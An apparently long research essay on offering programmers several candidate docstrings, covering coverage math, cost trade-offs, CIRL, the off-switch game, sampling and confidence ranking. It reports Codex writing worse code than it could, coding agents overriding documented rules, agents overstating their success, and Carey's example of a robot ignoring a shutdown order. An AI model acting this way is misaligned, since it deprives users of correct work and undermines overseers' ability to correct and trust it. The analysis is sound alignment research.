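In 2021, Chen and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish inability from misalignment, in an appendix on alignment (roughly, whether a model tries to do what its user wants). They counted a model as "intent misaligned" if it gives one output where the user would prefer another, and if it is capable both of producing the preferred output and of telling when the user wants it. A model counts as capable even if it would need a better prompt or a modest amount of fine-tuning to show the ability.

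Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex was misaligned by this definition. They placed three solved examples before each test problem, either correct or with subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than it was capable of writing, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. They assumed, but did not test, that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to recognise when a user wants correct code, and they conceded that the definition has problems.

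Many TiGanEval failures clearly satisfy the first condition. For the eight models in the results table, 40% of the requirements an owner complained about were still unmet two submissions later. The same models met 84% of those when the full instruction spelled them out, so they were usually able to write the code.

The second condition is harder to establish. The runs most likely to meet it are the 21% of failed runs in which the agent's own replay had printed the violation. Runs in which the agent replaced a documented rule with its own also qualify if it had read and understood the rule. If the agent followed the owner's mistaken belief, it did what the owner asked, and whether it could tell that the owner would prefer something else is debatable. An agent that never ran the decisive check didn't know, but the 2021 definition still counts it as capable if a better prompt would have made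 it run the check. Agents that got stuck mostly just failed. One could test this condition directly by showing the agent the relevant record after a failed run and asking which behaviour the owner would want. If it answered correctly, it could tell what the owner wanted and didn't act on it.

Li and colleagues' fine-tuning, which was small compared with a model's original training, let CodeLlama-7B complete more functions from the same files. By the same definition, the model's failures on those functions before fine-tuning would count as misalignment, though most people would call them careless reading.

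*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects to judging alignment by outcomes. It argues that unless the target is fixed beforehand, people can call almost any bad result unintended, so an agent should be judged only on what it could have known at the time. TiGanEval largely meets this objection, despite using the name "outcome alignment", because its requirements are fixed before the run and discoverable in the project. The objection applies more strongly to the 56% figure from real sessions, because the annotators looked back at what had turned out to be necessary.

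### What a list can add

An agent could offer the shop's owner a choice between "Retry every payment that times out" and "After a timeout, check whether the order is paid, and retry only if it isn't". An owner who had never thought about double charges would still recognise the second as right, but probably wouldn't give that answer to an open question. TiGanEval's simulated owner replies "I do not know" to anything outside its partial understanding and tells the agent to find out from the project.

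The agent can offer the second description only if it has found the problem. An agent that never opened the logs might offer three attempts or five, with or without a pause, and every option would charge customers twice. But an agent needs less confidence to list a possibility than to act on it, so a list might correct some of the runs in which the agent had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, and an agent that sticks to its own rule over several submissions may not list the alternative.

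A list of candidate specifications is most clearly useful for the requirements in the middle row of Feng and colleagues' table, where an agent could foresee what the user would want next but several exact behaviours were plausible. Agents almost never built the right one in advance, and reading more wouldn't have shown them which it was. For the 85 requirements that needed new information, the user has to supply the idea.

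A written description is useful even when the agent would have guessed correctly. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that models often satisfy requirements missing from their prompts, but inconsistently, and that this behaviour is more likely to get worse after a model update than behaviour the prompt specifies. If the owner has approved a sentence saying that each order is charged only once, the next model doesn't have to infer that requirement from the logs.

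## Why offer several readings instead of acting on the likeliest?

If a hundred programmers had identical files around `serialize_data`, and 60 wanted XML while 40 wanted JSON, even a model that read code perfectly could only give XML a 60% chance in each file. If it wrote XML every time, it would be wrong for 40 programmers, and rereading the file wouldn't help because the files are identical. *From Context to Intent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a revision of the study that introduced the reasoning template, has the model propose several docstrings because developers may have different goals for the same code.

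A model that acts on the most likely reading discards what it has inferred about the others. Common training methods encourage this. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards single replies that people rate highly, discourages models from asking questions or hedging.

It is also easier for a programmer to recognise the right description in a list than to write one in a blank docstring. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is writing the objective for a flight-booking agent. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She forgets to write down the second preference because the agent never picks an overnight flight in her tests, and it later books one. The remedy is to show her two candidate objectives, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the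 other to an $8 daytime flight. Picking the daytime flight reveals the preference she forgot.

In simulations, as few as five choices from small sets gave better results in new situations than picking the best objective from the full range. But Alice, who made the choices, was simulated too, so this doesn't show that real people choose well. Mindermann and colleagues expect nearly optimal answers when the set is small enough to inspect, and warn that objectives that differ in many ways are hard to compare. The same should be true of docstrings. Choosing between XML and JSON is easy, but comparing two descriptions that also differ in error handling and default values takes careful study.

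### How often will the list contain the right reading?

Suppose each sample from the model is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *k* samples include at least one right reading, called coverage here, is

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The term in brackets is the chance that one sample is wrong, and its *k*-th power is the chance that all *k* are wrong. With *p* = 0.3 and three samples, coverage is 66%, compared with 30% for one sample. If the samples always agree, coverage stays at 30%.

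Real models can fall between these figures, even though the software draws each sample independently, because *p* varies from function to function. If a model is right 60% of the time on half the functions and never on the other half, its average is still 30%, but three samples include the right reading only 47% of the time. Extra samples don't help with the functions it always gets wrong.

### Weighing a choice against a mistake

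Choosing from a list also takes the programmer time. In an invented example, a model gives three readings probabilities of 50%, 30% and 15%, which leaves 5% for readings it hasn't listed. Choosing takes one minute, and when the right reading is on the list, the programmer picks a wrong one 5% of the time. A wrong reading wastes 20 minutes.

Acting at once on the top reading fails half the time, so it costs 10 minutes on average. Offering all three succeeds if the right reading is listed (95%) and the programmer picks it (95%), which happens 90.25% of the time. The other 9.75% of cases cost 20 minutes each:

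$$1 + 0.0975 \times 20 = 2.95 \text{ minutes}$$

To get a general rule, let $p_1$ be the probability of the top reading, $L$ the total probability of the listed readings and $a$ the accuracy of the programmer's choice. Let $C$ be the cost of choosing and $E$ the cost of an error. Acting costs $(1-p_1)E$ on average and offering costs $C + (1-La)E$, so offering is cheaper when

$$C < (L \times a - p_1) \times E$$

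The bracket is the gain in the chance of building the right function. In the example it is about 40 percentage points, so a list is worth offering if choosing from it takes up to 8.05 minutes. If choosing still takes one minute, the programmer can be fairly careless, and offering a list is better than acting on the likeliest reading as long as they pick correctly more than about 58% of the time.

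Offering several readings can also produce the right function less often than acting on the likeliest one, even if choosing takes no effort. Suppose the likeliest reading has a 95% chance of being right, the list has a 99% chance of including the right reading, and the programmer picks wrongly 5% of the time even when the right reading is listed. Offering the list then leads to the right function in 0.99 × 0.95 = about 94% of cases, compared with 95% for acting at once, because the programmer would reject a correct first guess more often than they would fix a wrong one.

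The readings on the list should be distinct. If the model's probabilities in the first example are accurate, three random samples will often repeat the 50% reading and will include the right one only about 70% of the time. Listing the three most likely readings instead would include it 95% of the time. At 70% coverage, offering the list would take 7.7 minutes instead of 2.95.

Longer lists soon stop helping. Adding a fourth reading with a 3% chance of being the right one would save about 34 seconds on average, not counting the time spent reading it. If the longer list lowered the programmer's accuracy from 95% to 92%, that saving would disappear.

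### Mistakes that differ in cost or can be undone

Acting on the likeliest reading can waste more time on average, because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. For example, if a function is called `clean_old_records`, there might be an 80% chance that the programmer wants to delete the records and a 20% chance that they want to archive them. Archiving by mistake wastes 5 minutes, but deleting by mistake wastes 600. On average, deleting would therefore waste 120 minutes and archiving would waste 4.

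If choosing still takes one minute and the programmer still errs 5% of the time, offering both versions loses an average of 7.2 minutes, because the programmer occasionally picks deletion when the records should have been kept. The model does better to write the archiving version without asking, unless the programmer errs less than about 2.4% of the time. Programmers may well take more care when an option mentions deletion, in which case 5% is too high.

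Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out a similar trade-off in 1999 for LookOut, a program that guessed from an email whether its reader wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the probability, it did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar. For the choice between acting and doing nothing, the two options break even at

$$p^* = \frac{\text{cost of an unwanted action}}{\text{cost of an unwanted action} + \text{cost of a missed one}}$$

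If deletion is the action and archiving the default, the threshold is 600/605, so the model should delete only when the probability that the programmer wants deletion is above 99%. Horvitz also recommends doing less, but doing it correctly, when the goal is unclear. For example, when LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week.

Acting first is more attractive when the programmer can easily undo a mistake. In the three-reading example, offering a choice is no longer worthwhile if a wrong reading wastes less than about two and a half minutes. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this trade-off into a system that answers ambiguous factual questions. When its answer was final, one small model needed 5.6 questions on average to reach its best score. When a simulated user could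 correct the answer, the model scored slightly higher with 3.6 questions and corrections combined.

A mistake is quick to correct only if the programmer notices it early. Rewriting a `serialize_data` function that wrongly uses JSON takes a minute if the programmer spots the problem immediately, but much longer if an old client breaks first, so estimates of the time lost to an error should include the time spent discovering it.

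### Adding "none of these"

So far in the example, a programmer who doesn't find the right description picks a wrong one anyway. A "none of these" option lets them write their own. If that takes three minutes and they always notice when the right reading is missing, the average time for offering a list falls from 2.95 minutes to 2.10. When the top reading is 95% likely, offering a list would still be about a second slower on average than acting at once, even if the list took no time to read.

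*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that can ask a person to choose between plans. For example, someone tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model writes four candidate plans, and the software adds "an option not listed here" as a fifth choice. The robot keeps the options that score above a threshold and asks a person only if more than one remains. If the right action isn't among the plans, the person can supply it.

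The decision rule relies on a model's stated probabilities, which may be wrong. Ren and colleagues address this by setting the threshold using 400 example situations with known answers, so that the options kept include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 85%. Poor confidence scores may make the lists longer than necessary, but the guarantee still holds. It applies only to new situations drawn from the same source as the examples, so a threshold set on tidy open-source functions might not work on a company's old code.

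### Assistance under uncertainty

The case for offering alternatives is an instance of a more general theory about how to help someone when the helper is unsure of their goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on the human's goal, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act.

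"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that a human and a robot can cooperate optimally if the robot's behaviour depends only on the current situation and the probability it assigns to each possible goal. Knowing only the likeliest goal isn't enough. In one example, the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If it assigns equal probability to the human wanting only paperclips and wanting only staples, making 90 of one kind yields 45 useful items on average. Making 50 of each guarantees 50, so the mixed batch is the best choice even though it isn't ideal for either goal.

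Because the robot and the human share a reward, both benefit when the human teaches the robot the goal, even if this reduces the reward at first. Similarly, a programmer who chooses between docstrings spends a minute helping the system learn what they want.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) applies the idea to human oversight. A robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 if the human always decides correctly, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. With such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action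 would help or harm.

Proposing one docstring for a yes-or-no answer is close to this game, and offering a list extends it to several proposals. Like the decision rule, the result depends on the robot's uncertainty and the human's accuracy. If the human in the example decides correctly less than 60% of the time, the robot does better by acting, just as a free and complete list does worse than acting on the top reading when the programmer's accuracy is below that reading's probability. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when the human reasons imperfectly, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

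### When the programmer chooses badly

The guarantee that waiting never hurts requires a human who knows what is good for them and acts on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They then model a person who sometimes decides wrongly, but mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

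$$\Delta = \sigma^2 \times S - |\mu| \times P(\text{override})$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the robot's belief, and $S$ measures how strongly the human's decisions respond to the action's true value. The last factor is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is unsure and the human can judge the action's value well.

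A programmer may choose badly for reasons this model leaves out. The online shop's owner, who was mistaken about the timed-out payments, might think carefully and still choose to retry them all. That mistake would be costly and not random, and it would violate the assumption that the human knows the goal.

A standard theorem about information seems to contradict the case in which a free list did harm. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give a version of it:

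$$\text{average over answers of}\left[\max_{\text{action}} \text{value after the answer}\right] \;\ge\; \max_{\text{action}} \text{value now}$$

If answering takes no time or effort, asking the programmer can't hurt on average, because the system can still do what it would have done without the answer. But the theorem assumes that the system accurately models how people answer and weighs the answer as evidence, whereas a system that offers a list of docstrings normally has to follow the programmer's choice.

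The difference matters when the top reading is very likely. Suppose three listed readings have probabilities of 95%, 2% and 2%, and programmers pick a wrong option 5% of the time, split equally between the two wrong options. In 1,000 cases, about 24 programmers who want the first reading will pick the second by mistake, but only 19 will pick the second because they want it. A programmer who picks the second reading is therefore more likely to want the first. A system that accounted for this would ignore the choice or ask for confirmation.

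In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove that a robot with a correct model of an imperfect human can do better than one that follows every order. They still advise erring towards obedience, since the robot's model is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. For a coding tool, asking for confirmation is probably better than overruling an explicit choice, which few programmers would tolerate.

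### When the true goal is missing

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the human's goal is among the possibilities the robot considers. If XML isn't among the possibilities a code model considers, no answer about JSON formatting will lead the model to it. The same limit applies to the system in *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which turns differences between candidate programs into multiple-choice questions. Every candidate program must match exactly one answer to each question, but if the intended program isn't among the candidates, it may match none of them.

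Milli and colleagues simulated a robot whose model of the human lacked some of the features the human cared about. The robot disobeyed more often than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features to the model was much safer, and made the robot more obedient. This suggests that a coding model should consider a wide range of readings before it shortens the list. A programmer can reject an implausible candidate in a few seconds, but may end up with the wrong function if the intended reading is missing.

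They also found a way to tell when the robot's model is probably missing something. Under one common method of estimating goals, the human's first order should nearly always fit the model. If it often doesn't, the robot should simply obey. The equivalent for a coding tool would be a programmer who keeps choosing "none of these", which suggests that the candidates lack something more basic than better wording.

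*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a robot can do serious harm when its model contains an error it doesn't know about. In the paper's example, there is a 10% chance that the robot's formula for the human's reward has a plus sign where it should have a minus sign. A robot with this error may ignore an order to shut down because its formula assigns a high value to the harmful action. The possible loss is so large that the human's expected result is negative whatever orders they give. If the designers hard-wire the robot to obey the shutdown order, the human's expected gain is 0.9.

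A programmer's own description can provide a similar safeguard if the tool passes it unchanged to the model that writes the code. If the tool instead uses the description only to pick the nearest candidate, a programmer who types "XML" could still get JSON.

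## How are candidate descriptions sampled, ranked and chosen, and what does choosing gain?

Li and colleagues put a pause between the docstring and the code. The fine-tuned model works through the reasoning template and writes a docstring as before, but then it stops. It does this three times for the same function. The programmer can select one of the three docstrings, change a few words in it, or do both, and the model then writes the function body to match. For `serialize_data`, the list might be:

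```
1. Convert a record to a JSON string.
2. Convert a record to a JSON string that includes the format version.
3. Convert a record to XML text for legacy "v1" clients.
```

A programmer who wants XML picks the third description. Li and colleagues intend the editing step for small corrections, such as fixing a wrong argument type or keyword.

When the model writes the body, it receives the file name, the code above, the signature and the final docstring. According to the formula for this stage, it doesn't receive the reasoning that led to the docstring. Leaving the reasoning out is sensible after an edit, because the old reasoning might still support JSON when the docstring now specifies XML. It also differs slightly from the training examples, in which reasoning always came first. Li and colleagues describe writing the body as greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest fragment,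 but they also give a temperature of 0.2, which would allow a little randomness.

### How the sampling settings shape the list

The software samples the three docstrings at temperature 0.4 with a top-p of 0.95. At each step, it sorts the possible next fragments by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their total reaches the top-p value, and discards the rest. If five fragments have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 6%, 3% and 1%, it keeps the first three, rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%, and draws one. This keeps out rare fragments that would spoil the text.

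Temperature normally acts before top-p. It changes the probability of fragment *i* to

$$P_T(i) = \frac{P(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j P(j)^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.4 the exponent is 2.5, which increases the ratio between any two unequal probabilities. Suppose the next word in a docstring will name a format, and the model assigns 80% to JSON and 20% to XML. The ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 32 to 1, so JSON now has 97%. Because JSON alone exceeds the 95% cutoff, top-p discards XML, and even if the software drew a hundred docstrings, none would say XML at that point.

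With a 60–40 split against XML, each sample has a 27% chance of choosing XML, and three samples include it about 60% of the time. Without the temperature adjustment, they would include it 78% of the time. When there are only two options, the less likely one is never sampled once the other's probability reaches about 76%. These settings can therefore exclude a reading with a 20% chance of being right, which is often worth showing to the programmer.

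Unlike the docstrings in this example, real ones can diverge in more than one place. Each sample has its own reasoning trace, and a trace that focuses on the XML import may lead to an XML docstring. Still, the settings favour near-duplicates, and Li and colleagues don't report how often the three docstrings describe the same behaviour.

Higher temperatures seem better for generating a list of candidates. *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs* (2025) compared temperatures from 0 to 2.0 for ChatGPT. The overall share of plausible answers hardly changed, but ChatGPT produced at least one plausible answer for the most functions at 1.2 and 2.0. At low temperatures it could fail the same task every time, even one that looked easy. However, higher temperatures lowered its success rate on the easier functions. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*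 (2025) used a temperature of 1.0 for hard competition problems, to make the model explore more possibilities.

Raising the temperature may not make the samples varied enough, though. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) had 24 models, including three versions of CodeLlama, write 50 solutions to each of 1,000 programming-contest problems, and estimated how many different algorithms each set contained. The estimate was 4.84 for the most varied model and 14.27 for a smaller set of human solutions. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 added little variety, while asking the model for a solution unlike its earlier ones added much more.

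These were different ways to solve a fully described problem, not different readings of an unclear one. But a model that keeps repeating the same algorithm may well repeat the same docstring too. A tool could prompt the model for a description that differs from those already listed. Li and colleagues' models were never trained to do this, since every training example had a single docstring.

### Ranking docstrings by confidence

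Li and colleagues rank the candidates by "model confidence" but give no formula for it. The simplest measure is the probability that the model assigned to the whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its fragments:

$$P(\text{docstring}) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid \text{context},\ y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $L$ is the number of fragments. With some invented numbers, three docstrings might compare like this:

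| Docstring | Fragments | Average probability per fragment | Probability of the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serialize the record. | 4 | 0.60 | 13.0% |
| Return the record as JSON text. | 6 | 0.70 | 11.8% |
| Return the record as XML text for legacy "v1" clients, one element per field. | 16 | 0.85 | 7.4% |

Each additional fragment multiplies the total by a number below one, so this measure favours short texts. The vaguest description scores highest here, even though the model was less sure of each fragment in it. Sharma and David (2025) met an extreme form of this problem in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, where programs about 200 fragments long had probabilities too small for the computer to handle.

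The usual remedy is length normalisation, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead of adding them up:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(y_t \mid \text{context},\ y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

This ranks the docstrings by the third column of the table (strictly speaking, a geometric average), which reverses the order. The XML description is now first and "Serialize the record" is last.

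Length normalisation has its own bias, because predictable padding raises a docstring's score. If the JSON docstring went on to describe its argument in ten more fragments, each with a probability of 98%, its average would rise from 0.70 to 0.86. It would then overtake the XML docstring, although it would describe the same behaviour as before. Docstrings in Li and colleagues' format always end with descriptions of the arguments and the returned value, which are often easy to predict. *Calibration of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024) similarly found that later fragments in short descriptions of code had very high probabilities that overstated how often they were right, while earlier fragments were better calibrated. Scoring only the one-sentence summary might therefore work better than scoring the whole docstring.

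The ranking also depends on whether the score includes the reasoning trace. Suppose that, given the file, the model writes a trace favouring JSON nine times out of ten and one favouring XML the tenth time. The matching docstring might be 95% likely after either trace. A score for the docstring alone would then rate JSON and XML equally, because it measures how likely each docstring is given its own trace. Including the trace restores the nine-to-one difference but makes the text longer, which worsens the problems with length.

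Even if each docstring were scored perfectly, a less probable reading could rank first, because one reading can be worded in many ways. If three XML docstrings have probabilities of 5%, 4% and 4%, and one JSON docstring has 10%, the JSON docstring ranks first, although the XML reading has at least 13% in total. To rank readings, the software would have to recognise which docstrings mean the same thing and add up their probabilities.

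### Does a code model's confidence track correctness?

Sharma and David tested this by sampling five programs for each programming problem. The probability of the top program hardly predicted how many tests it would pass, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.17. They then grouped programs that behaved the same way and measured how widely the samples spread across the groups. On easy problems with GPT-3.5, this spread had a correlation of −0.56 with correctness, so more disagreement went with more errors. The correlation was still −0.51 when they counted every sample equally instead of using the model's probabilities. The correlations were weaker for an older model, CodeGen, at −0.24 and −0.31.

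Both models are old. These correlations compare different problems, so they are relevant to whether a tool can detect that the model is probably wrong. To rank a list, confidence has to distinguish between several answers to the same request, and two studies from 2026 measured directly whether it does.

Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, had five small models write ten versions of each of 145 Java functions. They compared three ways of picking one version: at random, by highest average log-probability, and with a "judge", a separate small model they had trained on about 19,500 programs labelled as correct or incorrect. The table gives the share of picks that passed the tests.

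| Model writing the code | Random | Highest confidence | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 32.4% | 33.6% | 44.7% |
| OpenCoder 1.5B | 37.4% | 40.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 37.7% | 39.7% | 52.1% |
| Phi-4 mini | 18.9% | 22.1% | 40.6% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 42.4% | 43.3% | 47.2% |

Choosing by confidence beat chance for every model, but only by 1 to 3 points with ten candidates and 0.7 to 1.6 points with two. Choosing with the judge gained 5 to 22 points from the same ten programs, so the ten often included a correct program that choosing by confidence missed. Gemma-3 gained least from the judge, which Crupi and colleagues attribute to its tendency to repeat the same program, leaving less to choose from.

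*Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues, 2026) used a model to recover source code from compiled programs. With 100 candidates per function, picking the most confident one beat a random pick by 5.1, 8.0, 0.9 and 5.7 points in four settings. A perfect selector would have gained between 16 and 33 points. Mächtle and colleagues suggest that confidence barely helped in the setting with the 0.9-point gain because real code contains project-specific helper functions, which make the model's probabilities too even to separate good candidates from bad. But the setting with the 5.7-point gain also used real code, so this can't be the whole explanation. If they are partly right, ranking could also be weak on DevEval, where most functions depend on other code from their project.

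In both studies the model started from a description or a compiled program, so most mistakes were presumably coding errors. A docstring that misreads what the programmer wants is a different kind of mistake, because it can be fluent, sensible and very probable. For example, JSON is more common than XML in recent code, so a model may be confident that the programmer wants JSON in almost any file that mentions serializing. Crupi and colleagues' judge wouldn't transfer directly either, since it compares a program with a description of what the program should do. One could instead train a judge to tell a function's true docstring from plausible wrong ones, given only the file.

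Other recent work examined whether confidence can serve as a probability of being right, which a tool would need before it could skip the list. *Functional Entropy* (2026) found that the probability of the whole sequence was among the worse measures. For SQL database queries, the average gap between confidence and success exceeded 70 percentage points in several cases. The probability of the least likely fragment was a better guide. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) found that raw probabilities were also poorly calibrated for individual lines and fragments.

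Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents judged finished attempts at 100 large programming tasks. The GPT agent predicted success 73% of the time, but the true rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini, and 61% and 27% for Claude. Gemini's estimates before the work began averaged 99%, leaving almost no room to rank one task above another. The agents did better when prompted to look for faults.

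Rescaling can lower inflated scores. "Calibration of Large Language Models on Code Summarization" reports very good calibration with rescaling and worked examples in the prompt, though it counted any summary that closely resembled a human-written one as correct. But most simple forms of rescaling don't change how candidates are ranked.

Ranking probably contributes nothing to Li and colleagues' results. They sample three docstrings and offer all three, so confidence only sets the order. Their simulated user compares every docstring with the right answer, so shuffling the list wouldn't change its choice. For a real programmer, the order could save some reading, or it could draw them to the first option whether or not it is right. Ranking would matter more if the tool sampled ten docstrings and showed the best three, because a bad ranking could then exclude the right one.

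### What choosing and editing gained

No programmers took part in the experiment. To simulate a choice, Li and colleagues reused the small language model behind their docstring similarity scores, which turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. They then picked the candidate whose embedding was closest to that of the reference docstring:

$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_{i}\ \frac{e(d_i) \cdot e(d_{\text{ref}})}{\lVert e(d_i) \rVert\, \lVert e(d_{\text{ref}}) \rVert}$$

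Here $e(d_i)$ is the embedding of the *i*-th candidate, and the fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. To simulate editing, they replaced one to three words in the parts that identify the arguments and returned value, copying the correct words from the reference docstring. They did not change the descriptive sentences.

The table gives pass@1 on the same 1,211 DevEval functions as before. In the last column, the model received the reference docstring itself.

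| Model | Reasoning alone | Selecting | Editing | Both | Reference docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 26.34% | 27.75% | 27.83% | 29.15% | 32.29% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 27.81% | 28.65% | 29.56% | 30.72% | 35.18% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 29.48% | 30.05% | 31.30% | 31.71% | 34.27% |

On average, selecting added 0.9 points, editing added 1.7 and doing both added 2.7. About three quarters of the total improvement over direct completion by the untrained models came from fine-tuning, and a quarter came from the interaction.

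Selecting gives 17, 10 and 7 more correct functions for the three models. Changing docstrings will fix some functions and break others, so small net gains are hard to tell from luck. If 50 functions switched between passing and failing, chance alone would typically produce a net gain or loss of about 7. Selecting and editing together give between 27 and 35 more correct functions, which is less likely to be luck. These gains are also close to the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that selecting and editing mostly fix different functions.

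Changing up to three words did more than choosing between whole descriptions, possibly because a wrong return value fails almost any test. For example, a docstring for `load_settings` might say that it returns a `dict` when the rest of the project expects a `Settings` object. The code will then fail even if the docstring describes perfectly what the function does. Editing one word fixes this, whereas choosing helps only if one of the three candidates already gives the right return type.

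Selecting a docstring also raised its similarity to the reference by 1.7 to 3.3 points out of 100, and editing raised it by 0.3 to 0.7. Editing still produced more working functions for all three models, though by only one function for CodeLlama-7B. Li and colleagues present the higher similarity as evidence that interaction brings the docstring closer to what the programmer wants. For selection, this is almost circular, because they used the same embedding model to choose the docstring and to score the choice.

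The results on the newer functions from ComplexCodeEval are less encouraging. Selecting changed the three models' CodeBLEU scores by +1.1, +1.8 and −0.1 points, and editing changed them by +0.7, −0.1 and −0.7. Doing both raised every model's score, but by only 1.2, 0.2 and 0.6 points.

### How close is this to the best possible result?

Li and colleagues call the scores with the reference docstring an "oracle" and treat them as an upper limit. They say that interaction narrows the gap to this limit to under 3% on average across their measures, though the gap on pass@1 alone averages 3.4 points.

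The oracle scores may understate the upper limit. For CodeLlama-7B and DeepSeek-Coder, they are identical to the scores of the untrained models given the reference docstring, so the comparison is between a trained model with an inferred docstring and an untrained model with the reference one. Fine-tuning without any reasoning had already raised CodeLlama-7B's score by 2.2 points, so a trained model with the reference docstring might well score higher than 32.29%. The interactive system would then be further from the best possible result than it seems.

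Even by the existing measure, selection achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Replacing the inferred docstring with the reference would raise CodeLlama-7B's score by 6.0 points, and selecting from three candidates raised it by 1.4. For the two larger models, selection achieved at most about an eighth of the possible gain. Possible explanations include that the candidates were too similar, that all three were wrong, or that the simulated user missed the right one.

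Li and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations without recruiting participants, by generating code from all three docstrings and running the tests. The share of functions for which at least one version passes would show how much a perfect chooser could gain. The interactive system also leaves out the reasoning trace when it writes the code, so the score of a randomly picked docstring would show how much of the gain comes from choosing. The score of the top-ranked docstring would test the ranking.

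### A programmer who already knows the answer

The simulated user has the finished description, so it always replaces the wrong words with the right ones and never changes a correct word. A real programmer may not have decided what to do with missing values, or may get tired, skim three paragraphs of similar text and take the first. They also have to notice that a word is wrong before they can edit it. The measured gain from editing is therefore probably higher than programmers would get in ordinary use.

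The simulation may also miss some of the benefit. Two docstrings that differ only in "JSON" and "XML" can have very similar embeddings, and other differences in wording could outweigh the one that matters. A programmer who needs XML would notice that difference immediately, and could also change "JSON" to "XML" in the summary sentence, which the simulated editor never does. When none of the three candidates is right, the simulated user still picks the closest, whereas a person could reject them all. Because Li and colleagues didn't observe programmers with goals of their own, the study can't show whether the simulation overstates or understates the overall gain.

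Li and colleagues also excluded the time that choosing takes from their speed measurements because the interaction is hard to quantify. The break-even rule for offering a list gives a rough limit on that time. If a wrong function wastes 20 minutes, as in the earlier example, a gain of 0.9 percentage points justifies spending up to about 11 seconds per function on choosing. The gain from selecting and editing together justifies up to about 32 seconds.

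Asking for a docstring lengthened CodeLlama-7B's output by about 120 tokens, so three full docstrings would probably take more than a minute to read. Three one-sentence summaries might take ten seconds. With gains this small, offering full docstrings for every function would take more time than it saves, unless mistakes waste much more time than in this example or real programmers choose much better than the simulated programmer.

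## What happens when every sample makes the same mistake?

Three docstrings for `serialize_data` can be worded differently but all specify JSON, which leaves a programmer who wants XML with no suitable option. Programs are easier to compare than descriptions because a computer can run them.

### Grouping programs by what they do

A tool can sample several programs for one request, run them all on the same inputs, and group those that give the same outputs. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) calls the list of a program's outputs its execution signature, and a group of programs with identical signatures a behavioural cluster. A cluster's share of the samples serves as its probability.

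The tool doesn't need the right outputs, because it only compares the programs with one another. A model usually writes a few starting inputs, and a simple routine then varies them, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples spread over the clusters. If cluster *i* has probability $p_i$, then

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

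Suppose that out of ten bodies for `serialize_data`, seven return plain JSON, two return JSON with the format version added, and one returns XML. With natural logarithms,

$$\text{SE} = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

If all ten samples return plain JSON, the entropy is zero. It can also be zero because the test inputs don't reveal how the samples differ. For example, two function bodies that treat missing values differently will end up in the same cluster unless a test record has a missing value.

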